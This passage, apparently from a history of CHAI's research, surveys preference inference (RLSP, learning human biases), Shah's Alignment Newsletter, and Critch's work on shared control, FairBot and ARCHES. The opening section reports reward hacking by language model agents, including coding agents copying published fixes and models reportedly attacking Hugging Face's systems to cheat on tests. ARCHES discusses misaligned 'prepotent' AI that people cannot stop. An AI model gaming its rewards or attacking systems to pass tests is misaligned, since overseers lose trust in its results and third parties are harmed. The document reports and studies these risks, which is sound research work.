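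In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grids like those in the early papers, without describing the goal to them. On the tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points of visible reward but only 3.4 of the hidden reward, which measured what the designer wanted. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models widened such gaps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on a test of whether an agent resists interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

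Developers now mostly try to find and suppress reward hacking during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that looked up the published fix for a bug they were supposed to repair themselves. The developers added training examples in which the model corrects its own faulty reasoning, and they checked the tasks before and during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the reward designer's job. A language model reads samples of output during training and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. This allowed longer training on counselling and creative writing before quality declined. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few earlier training runs to predict when at least half of a new run's samples will contain hacking.

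Rogero concluded that nobody has a solution that will keep working as models become more capable. The evidence on whether capable models hack more often is mixed, but their methods have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied the limit of this trend. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount makes it safe and still useful. The result covers both learned and written rewards. It also seems to apply to an IRD robot that infers the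 reward once and never consults the designer again, because its posterior then amounts to a fixed rule for scoring outcomes. A robot that kept asking the designer questions would have no fixed objective, but the method for choosing those questions has so far been tested only with simulated designers.

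## Rohin Shah's work on inferring preferences with less help from people

Active inverse reward design still depends on a person answering questions. Rohin Shah, one of its joint first authors, published two papers in 2019 on methods that need less help from people. In the first, a robot treats the state of a room that people have been using as evidence of what they want. In the second, a robot tries to learn people's systematic mistakes from their behaviour, so that no programmer has to describe them.

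Shah had left programming languages research for CHAI because he wanted to work on safe AI, and he wrote regularly for the forums where rationalists and effective altruists discussed it. Abbeel and Dragan, who already had established research programmes, co-wrote both papers. Because Shah wrote both for the forums and for academics, it is easier than usual to tell what came from the forums and what came from his advisers.

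### What an unbroken vase reveals

People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a room they have lived in contains clues to their preferences. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its path. If the robot follows her instruction literally, it will walk through the vase. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't help, because it learns from observed behavior and the robot has never seen Alice do anything. But she has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she took care not to break it.

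To use this clue, the robot needs the probability of finding the room in its present state $s_0$ if Alice's preferences are θ. She has made $T$ moves since some earlier state $s_{-T}$. The robot saw none of them, so it adds up every past that could have led to $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\,a_{-T},\,\dots,\,s_{-1},\,a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

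Here $\pi_t$ is the chance that a noisily rational Alice makes each move, and $P$ is the chance of each next state.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. The direct route saves her 1 point of effort but breaks the vase. The robot initially assigns a 50% chance that she doesn't care about the vase and a 50% chance that she loses 5 points if it breaks. With β = 1, she takes the longer route 27% of the time if she doesn't care and 98% of the time if she does. When the robot finds the vase intact, it raises the chance that she cares to 79%. If it knows that she has crossed three times, choosing her route independently each time, it raises the chance to 98%. The robot can't learn whether she likes walking on the carpet if the carpet looks the same whichever way she went.

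Real rooms have too many possible pasts to list. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), therefore improves a guess step by step:

1. It guesses θ and computes how a noisily rational Alice with those preferences would act.
2. It works out how probable each past is, given that guess and the present state.
3. For each past, it finds the change in θ that would make Alice's moves more likely, as IRL does with moves it has seen.
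4. It averages these changes, giving more weight to the more probable pasts, then adjusts θ and repeats.

A standard technique called dynamic programming performs the second, third and fourth steps without going through the pasts one by one.

The inferred reward is not much use by itself. The robot assumes that Alice was steering towards the present state, so maximising that reward usually means leaving everything alone. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) used chores to illustrate the problem, since a chore requires changing the house when most changes would make it worse. The robot therefore maximises the sum of the inferred reward and the one Alice wrote, with a number λ setting their relative weight.

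### Trains, apples and batteries

The researchers built a set of small grid worlds in which the written reward leaves out something Alice wants. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed the written reward alone and with two methods that penalise side effects without inferring anyone's preferences. One penalises any change in the room's features. The other, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted:

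| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no written reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the written reward says so | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
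| Train needs a battery, but the written reward omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's own route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot penalised for any change immediately broke the toy train to stop it moving. RLSP ignored the train's position, which did not help explain the state of the room. In the orchard, a basket that had started empty held two apples. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples there, so the robot picked more. In the battery tests, one of Alice's two batteries was gone and the train was running. This gave RLSP little evidence of whether she wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, but either preference led the robot to put the second battery in the train.

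It failed with the distant vase because none of Alice's sensible routes went near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase on its way to a different door.

The researchers designed these worlds to show the method's properties, and they tuned λ for every method. Tuning is easy for a tester who knows the true reward, but a robot's owner would have to set λ without knowing how well each value works.

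### Guessing at the past

In the tests above, the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. The researchers next had it treat every starting state as equally likely. The robot then usually inferred weaker preferences, since some of the apples, for example, might have been in the basket all along. It still behaved well, and it now avoided the distant vase too. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase was now evidence that she wanted to avoid breaking it.

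The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes she has made only one or two moves, almost any goal could explain them, and it performs worse. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at finding tasks, since someone who picked two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. It fails the battery test because the only past that fits is one where Alice waited until the 98th step to change the battery, and hardly any preferences explain that.

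RLSP also relied on a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features. If the model left out the fact that dust settles by itself, the robot might infer that Alice likes her vases dusty. The algorithm also assumed that Alice had finished carrying out her plan by the time the robot arrived, so a robot that arrived the day before she moved house might infer that she likes having cardboard boxes around.

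People also depend on conditions that nobody arranged. For example, the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because nobody put it there. Filan raised this point early in the project. Shah and colleagues thought this limitation mattered little for household robots but could become important for more capable systems.

A reader suggested combining RLSP with inverse reward design. Shah replied that a robot could first form a belief about Alice's preferences from the reward she wrote, then update it using the state of her house. He thought the combination would be hard to test in the existing grid worlds, because no one had lived in Lavaland and left evidence of their preferences there. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) continued the work on RLSP. Open Philanthropy supported both this paper and the original.

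### Mistakes that look like preferences

RLSP assumes that Alice makes only random mistakes, so the robot still interprets a systematic mistake, such as the late-evening coffee that an owner always regrets, as a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If a robot attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards, it might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

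This was Shah's first project at CHAI, although it appeared four months after the vase paper. He told Filan (2020) in an interview that he had expected a superintelligent system to act as if it were maximising some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. IRL was a natural way to find that function, but it assumed people were close to optimal. Listing every human bias by hand seemed hard, so he wanted to see whether a neural network could learn them.

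Filan asked whether this was "literally impossible". Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divided a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the robot knows what the person would do in every situation.

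For example, all of these explanations fit the late coffee drinker equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A good night's sleep, and also coffee | She gives in to temptation |
| Exactly what she does | She always takes the best option |
| The opposite of what she does | She always takes the worst option |
| Nothing | She acts from fixed habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that having the robot prefer the simplest explanation makes things worse. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The last three add only a few lines to that, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The first also has to include how strong the temptation is and when it occurs. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed to experiments in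 which seeing an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. A realistic planner would need many details of this kind.

They did not prove that the realistic explanation is longer, and their results depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is the shortest program. Their point about opposites is harder to rebut, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

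People still judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people must share "normative assumptions" about what someone wants and how sensibly they act, which people cannot have learned from observation alone. A robot would need some of these assumptions too.

### Two assumptions and a neural planner

Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough to leave room for unknown biases. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. Shah admitted to Filan that he could not define this formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every environment is still technically one planner. In practice, he used one network for all environments and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

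The network was a value iteration network, which Abbeel and others had introduced in 2016. It imitates the standard method for finding the best route on a grid, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The researchers could train the network to predict behaviour from a known reward, or hold it fixed and search for the reward that best explained some behaviour.

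The theorem still applied, so they needed a further assumption and tried two:

- **The person is close to optimal.** They trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. A planner that starts near perfection is unlikely to end up as one that always does the worst thing.
- **The robot knows what the person wants in some tasks.** They gave the robot the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. The network learned the person's biases from these, and the robot then inferred the other 1,000 rewards.

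Filan described a technique from economics that lets an experimenter know exactly what people want. The experimenter pays them in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of the prize and so are worth exactly twice as much as one.

The demonstrators were programs on 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One was perfect and five had biases. Of these five, one was short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two overvalued rewards that were close at hand. One of the last two foresaw its own temptation and took a detour to avoid it. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors. The table gives the true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

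| How the robot models the person | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfection | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns biases, starts near perfection | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learns biases, knows some rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns biases, no further assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
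| Exact planner, fixed model | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

With no further assumption, the robot did little better than if it had pursued a random reward, as the theorem suggests. With either assumption, learning beat the better of the two fixed models by 7 to 10 points on average. But when demonstrators made no random errors, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed perfection. Much of the gain came from not having to decide in advance whether a person makes random errors. Learning biases helped most clearly with the noisy demonstrators that overvalued nearby rewards, where knowing some of the rewards raised the score from about 76% to almost 99%.

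Shah and colleagues were discouraged that the exact planner beat every network on demonstrators without random errors, even though five of the six were biased. They suspected that a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and finding that square is most of the task. They concluded that using an approximate network hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. That is true for the demonstrators without random errors, but when demonstrators made random errors, the exact planner fell to 48% because its model of the person was wrong, and both learned planners did far better.

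Shah told Filan that he had expected knowledge of some rewards to help much more than it did. By 2020 he mostly agreed with Filan that noisy rationality is a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. But a robot that assumes noisy rationality still misinterprets systematic mistakes. Shah gave the example of a robot that sees someone eat cake and might conclude that she doesn't care about her health. Filan objected that the robot would also see her put on a seatbelt. Shah answered that a robot that assumed perfect rationality would then decide that she minds dying in a crash but not dying from the effects of eating cake.

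Two other CHAI recruits, Chan and Critch, later worked with Dragan on *Human irrationality* (2021), in which people's biases sometimes help a robot infer what they want. In one example, a rational person avoids a hole whatever she wants, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the robot where that reward is. They also found that a wrong model of a bias can lead to poor inferences, according to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022). The assistant in that paper learns a person's biases and goals while advising her, and concentrates on the uncertainties that affect its decisions.

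### What came from the forums

The identifiability problem circulated on blogs before it appeared as a theorem in a paper. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that inferring a person's goals would be hard even with unlimited data on their behavior. Armstrong published an informal version of his argument on LessWrong in October 2017, two months before his paper with Mindermann. MIRI, one of Armstrong's affiliations, helped fund that paper.

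Shah and colleagues cited Christiano's post and the theorem when they explained why reward and bias cannot be separated. They also cited two 2017 blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, one written with Owain Evans, on the damage that a wrong model of people can do. The papers on CIRL and inverse reward design cited nothing by MIRI, so these communities' influence on the bias paper is much better documented.

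The theorists also drew on ideas from CHAI. In a later version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann thanked Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Gleave and Shah, along with Yudkowsky and Christiano. They also praised an anonymous conference submission as "a promising first try". The submission described a planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to biased behaviour, so it was almost certainly an early version of Shah's paper. Mindermann had already written a paper with Shah, so he could have told Armstrong about the work.

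Shah's advisers supplied much of the method. The bias paper uses Abbeel's network, and it states a hypothesis and lists the variables the researchers changed, as in a psychology experiment. When Filan asked why, Shah said "the actually correct answer is I am advised by Anca", meaning Dragan. The vase paper draws less on the forums. It builds on a 2010 version of IRL and takes relative reachability from researchers at DeepMind, though it cites a post by Alex Turner on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research linked to LessWrong.

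### The newsletter and the sequence

Shah also carried ideas between the two groups through his writing. He had been sending CHAI a weekly email summarising new work on AI alignment, and in 2018 he made it public as the Alignment Newsletter. The first issue, on 9 April, went to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers, and Shah (2019), in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, said it was what he was best known for. By September 2019 it had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt of the Future of Humanity Institute published it, with help from BERI. It had more than 2,600 subscribers by March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. The latest issue in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition, is number 173, from July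 2022.

These numbers are small for a newsletter but large for such a small field. Subscribers could follow university papers without reading conference proceedings, and CHAI's researchers could keep up with the forums. Shah also wrote about his own vase paper for both audiences, once on Berkeley's AI research blog and once on the Alignment Forum, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019).

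His other large project for the forums was *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts that ran from autumn 2018 to February 2019. Its first part is about "ambitious" value learning, which means inferring a utility function that a powerful AI system could safely maximise. It reprints the posts by Christiano and Steinhardt that the bias paper cites, along with Armstrong's informal argument. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah explained why the identifiability problem matters so much for this plan. Developers will want systems that do better than people, and a system can do that only if it can tell people's goals from their mistakes.

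In the second part, Shah questioned whether an AI system needs a utility function at all. According to a common argument, a superintelligent agent must act as if it were maximising one, since otherwise people could exploit its inconsistencies. Shah replied that this places no real limit on behaviour, because some utility function fits anything an agent might do. About a year after joining CHAI, he had thus publicly rejected the argument that led to his first project there. The third part covers "narrow" value learning, in which a system learns what people want in particular tasks, asks when it is unsure, and follows human norms.

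Some of the sequence's readers were at universities, though nobody seems to have counted its readers overall. Ten days after the last post, a seminar in Cambridge's engineering department discussed the first part. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, Garriga Alonso (2019) introduced the subject there as the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, which Shah was challenging. That May, Shah answered questions about the sequence and his work at CHAI for the AI Safety Reading Group, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019).

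### Shah's doubts

By the sixth year of his PhD, Shah was looking for alternatives to reward functions for specifying good behaviour, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*. He had also become less alarmed than many in the field. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he partly endorsed arguments that advanced AI may turn out safe by default.

In December 2020, shortly before he moved to DeepMind, Shah told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" the bias paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. He was fairly confident that nobody could make a system safe by learning a reward function from behaviour and then maximising it perfectly. He still expected AI systems to infer preferences, but from many kinds of evidence. An assistant asked to design a city might read books on planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the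 person who asked. Filan suggested that watching people might supply a fifth of what the assistant needed to know, but Shah thought the share would be much smaller.

Filan preferred that researchers aim at well-defined tasks, such as planning a city, rather than at systems that make a person's life better in general. A city is a narrower goal, and people can inspect the result. Shah answered that safety would come mostly from a system trying to help, whatever the task. As an example, he said he had once remarked that the newsletter could use a nicer design, and Arndt and a colleague at BERI produced one, sending him their plans for approval as they worked. He wanted AI systems to handle vague requests in the same way, and thought assistance games described this kind of helpfulness well.

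## Andrew Critch's work on shared control and cooperating programs

The household robot has so far had one owner, whose preferences it tries to learn. Andrew Critch, who came to CHAI from MIRI in February 2017, worked mainly on how one machine should serve several owners who disagree, and how separate machines could come to cooperate. His models mostly take everyone's preferences as given, so very little of this work is reward learning. He had his main results on both questions before he joined CHAI.

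### One robot, two owners

On 25 January 2017, shortly before Critch started at CHAI, MIRI announced his new result on how two parties could share control of an AI system. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch had in mind two nations deciding whether to build a very powerful system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own and race the other, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. MIRI added that whose values such a system has matters much less than whether it is aligned with anyone's.

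The same problem arises on a smaller scale when Alice and Bob buy a robot together and have to agree in advance on its policy. They will want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if they share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, with weights that never change, so they only have to bargain over the weights.

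Critch found that fixed weights can fail when the owners' beliefs differ. In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who disagree about what colour it will be, though neither cares about the colour. A disagreement about the weather would work just as well. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With equal fixed weights, the robot splits the cake, and each owner gets 20. But both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it rains and Bob gets it if it stays dry. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

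No fixed weights lead to this bet. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the cake whatever the weather. If it is below one third, Bob always gets the cake, and in between the robot always splits it. A Pareto-optimal robot instead has to change the weights as it observes the world:

$$w_j(t) \propto w_j \, P_j(o_1,\dots,o_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here $w_j$ is the starting weight of owner $j$, and $P_j$ is the probability, under that owner's prior beliefs, of everything the robot has observed, given its actions. If the weights start equal and it rains, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

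The robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well a plan would serve her, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it would serve him. It never averages the two forecasts. If their forecasts always agree, the probabilities in the formula are equal and the weights stay fixed, which is Harsanyi's result.

Because the robot can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of what the two owners expect to get. The proof then introduces an imaginary hidden coin, weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, which is a device much like the imaginary coordinator in the CIRL paper. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. A robot that does as well as possible in this imaginary world also maximises the weighted sum. It cannot see the coin, so it treats each observation as evidence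 about how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule gives the formula. Critch conceded that the mathematics was simple, and took this as a sign that there were more easy results to find.

### Would the owners accept the outcome?

The formula determines how the weights change but not their starting values. A policy of doing whatever Alice wants is also Pareto optimal, and Critch said that two nations would not agree to it. The formula also does not guarantee that both owners will do better by sharing a robot than by choosing an alternative, such as buying separate ones.

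The gain from the bet also exists only in the owners' forecasts. Whether or not it rains, one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing, so their utilities add up to 30, compared with 40 if they had split it. If the real chance of rain is 50%, each averages 15 from the bet, though both expected 27.

The new weights apply to everything the robot does afterwards. Suppose the day after the rain it can do either a job worth 10 to Alice or one worth 50 to Bob. It does Alice's, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 0.1 × 50 = 5. If the owners make the same forecasts again and it rains again, Alice's weight rises to almost 99%. A dry day would make the weights equal again. An owner who gave no chance to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

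*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a grid with two goals. The first owner wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ground was slippery, so that one move in five would go astray. On firm ground, the robot set out for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in the first owner's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight in a row multiplied them by about 6, and the robot turned towards goal 1. On slippery ground, the first move went astray, and the first owner lost all influence because they had thought this impossible.

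The researchers worried that the losing owner might stop cooperating, so they estimated what that owner would expect at each step. On firm ground, the second owner stayed optimistic until the robot turned, then expected much less. Even then, that owner might not concede the bet, because eight successful moves in a row still happen 17% of the time on slippery ground, so the loss could look like bad luck.

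In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) acknowledged that an agreement of this kind helps only if both sides still honour it after the bets are settled. A couple might accept losing a cake, but a nation that had just lost most of its say over a powerful AI system would have a strong reason to withdraw, and the model includes nothing to stop it.

A NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) called the paper "conceptually genius" but raised a similar doubt, that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also thought that owners might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely.

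The cake example shows that the rule can reward lying, although another reviewer hoped it would discourage lying because owners gain influence by predicting well. Suppose Alice still believes that the chance of rain is 0.9 but reports 0.5. If it rains, her weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, and she still gets the whole cake. If it stays dry, her weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36, just enough for the robot to split the cake. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she reports honestly. Bob expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than he would get from an even split without any bet.

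In 2017, Critch listed honest reporting among the open problems. By 2020, according to Russell, CHAI had unpublished work on giving people an incentive to reveal their preferences truthfully.

The model also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen a weather report that Alice has not, she should learn from him before she bets against him. Critch suggested that she might give up some of her weight in return for the information, but he had no procedure for such a trade.

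### What changed between the drafts

The work appeared in three versions with the same main theorem. Critch wrote the first alone, and a revision from May 2017 lists both MIRI and CHAI as his affiliations. The revision ends with a problem typical of MIRI's research, which is that a real machine is part of the world it reasons about and that others might copy or simulate it. It cites several papers by MIRI researchers on such questions.

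Critch and Russell left this problem out. They added more familiar uses, such as office software that a team controls or a security system that several companies share. Desai's version added the grid experiment. Neither later paper cites anything by MIRI, so their reference lists don't show that MIRI had announced the result as its own. The CIRL paper's reference list warrants the same caution, although Russell's grant proposal provides separate evidence there.

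The name "negotiable reinforcement learning" is somewhat misleading. As one reviewer objected, the robot plans with models its owners supply in advance rather than learning from rewards. Critch knew that people can rarely write down their utility functions, and he suggested that a machine might learn them through CIRL. This would have connected his work to the centre's reward-learning research, but none of the three papers attempted it.

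### Programs that read each other's code

Critch's other main result is about separate machines. Suppose two programs that can read each other's source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *osgt is weird*, Critch described a program for this game called FairBot. It searches every string of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided *k* is large enough for the proof to fit, and defects against one that always defects, because no such proof exists.

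Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other as long as *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. The cook and the kitchen robot in Fisac's work faced a similar regress. Here, the regress seems to rule out any finite proof, which would lead both programs to defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so it can also prove S.

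The argument for the theorem is short:

1. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". Logicians have a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of S.
3. By assumption, S is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, S is true.
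4. Step 3 has just proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true.

The original theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, whereas FairBot stops searching at *k* characters. Critch (2016) proved a version for systems with limited resources, in which S can depend on *k*. Roughly, suppose the system can prove that, for all large *k*, S is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then the system can prove S for every *k* above some threshold. One argument covers all these values, so applying it to a particular *k* adds little more to the proof than the number itself. The resulting proof is much shorter than *k* characters, so FairBot finds it.

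If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it cannot be exploited. It can also cooperate with programs that are not exact copies of it. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can cooperate by checking whether their source code is identical, but a single extra blank line could end that cooperation.

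Barasz (2014) and five co-authors, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, had already found a more robust form of cooperation based on proofs. But according to MIRI, some readers objected that the methods relied on imaginary devices that answer questions no computer can, and doubted that all the results would hold for finite programs. Critch's theorem removed this objection for programs like FairBot, but not for all the programs in the earlier paper. In 2021, the researchers added a note to that paper stating that bounded versions of their results still had no proof.

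FairBot is also too slow to be practical, because there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits to search, and a useful proof would be far longer. Critch thought such results mattered mainly because they show how counterintuitive these games can be, and he wanted researchers to understand them before anyone built many agents that can read and write code.

### From MIRI to a journal

CHAI's progress report labels this result "Started at MIRI". Russell says researchers at MIRI conjectured it but found it difficult to formalise rigorously enough for peer review. Critch first developed his formal version at MIRI, then took it through peer review at CHAI.

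The dates support this. Critch posted the paper on 12 February 2016, five months after he joined MIRI and six months before CHAI opened. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it online on 2 April 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019). The abstract of the 2016 version already described both main results, and the journal lists MIRI as his only affiliation. CHAI probably gave him a post in which he could finish the work and contributed little of the mathematics.

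That contribution still had some value, because Open Philanthropy had hoped that an academic centre would make AI safety respectable, and a MIRI conjecture appeared in an established logic journal. But that took more than three years, and the result has no direct connection to learning what people want.

### The 2018 course and ARCHES

In the autumn of 2018, Critch and Russell taught a graduate course at Berkeley called "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence". The title referred to advanced AI more directly than that of the 2016 course, "Human-Compatible AI". Critch cites the course as an example of his interest in working with students on how to organise a society with powerful AI systems. Graduate students who helped teach CHAI's courses said designing and running them improved their understanding of the field.

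In June 2020, Critch and David Krueger, who was at the Montreal AI institute Mila, set out a much broader programme in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The paper examined 29 directions for technical research and how each might reduce the risk of human extinction. They compared their agenda with several others on AI safety, including two by MIRI, but wrote that they knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

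Critch and Krueger's central concept is "prepotence". Roughly, a prepotent AI system would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and people would be unable to stop it. Such a system need not be superintelligent or even as generally capable as a person. Critch and Krueger considered several ways a misaligned prepotent system might come into use. For example, its developers might fail to recognise how powerful it was, or somebody might release it on purpose. They also considered social conditions that would make this more likely, including the development races that had motivated Critch's work on shared control.

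They sorted the research directions by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, counting a group that acts as one as a single person:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 12 | 8 |
| **Several people** | 5 | 4 |

Nearly all of CHAI's work on reward learning belongs in the top left cell, which contains twelve research directions. One is preference learning, and another, close to corrigibility, is shutting systems down safely and handing control back to people. Critch's own interests also recur in the agenda, with one direction on equilibria between programs that can read each other's code and another on ways for several people to share control over what a system does.

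In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger discussed the possible harms of each research direction alongside its benefits, and remarked that the document would have been almost empty if they had included only research with no potential for harm. They did not argue that extinction was likely or that any direction deserved priority, so ARCHES is more useful as a survey of possible topics than as a research plan.

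### From one human and one machine to many

Three months after ARCHES appeared, Russell wrote that a game with one human and one robot can also represent all of humanity and all its machines, with each group treated as a single agent. This simplification leaves out conflicts among people and among machines. CHAI now planned to study assistance games with many humans and many robots. Russell credited ARCHES with identifying the major and understudied risk that independently built AI systems might interact in ways nobody had analysed. He expected this topic to become a significant part of the centre's research.

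Critch's influence is clearest in CHAI's plans for research on many machines. CHAI proposed to make his work on FairBot practical with "proof-carrying code", in which a program comes with a proof of its good behaviour. Another program then only has to check the proof, which is far easier than searching for one. Michael Dennis, one of the PhD students who started in 2016, was working on a different approach that used agents whose beliefs can depend on their own policies. The plans also included the study of machines that are part of their own environment, a MIRI topic that had dropped out of the papers on shared control. CHAI hoped to work on it with MIRI.

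CHAI's interest in serving many people also had sources other than Critch. Its first list of research topics, from August 2016, already included trade-offs among people, and Gates had studied how people mediate among agents with different aims. In spring 2020, Russell, the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday, and the economist Shachar Kariv taught a course, without Critch, that was mainly about making decisions on behalf of many people. The plans that followed included old problems from moral philosophy, such as what a machine should do about sadistic preferences or about decisions that affect how many people will exist. Critch's theorem about weights was CHAI's main published result in this area, but the questions had been on Russell's agenda from the start.

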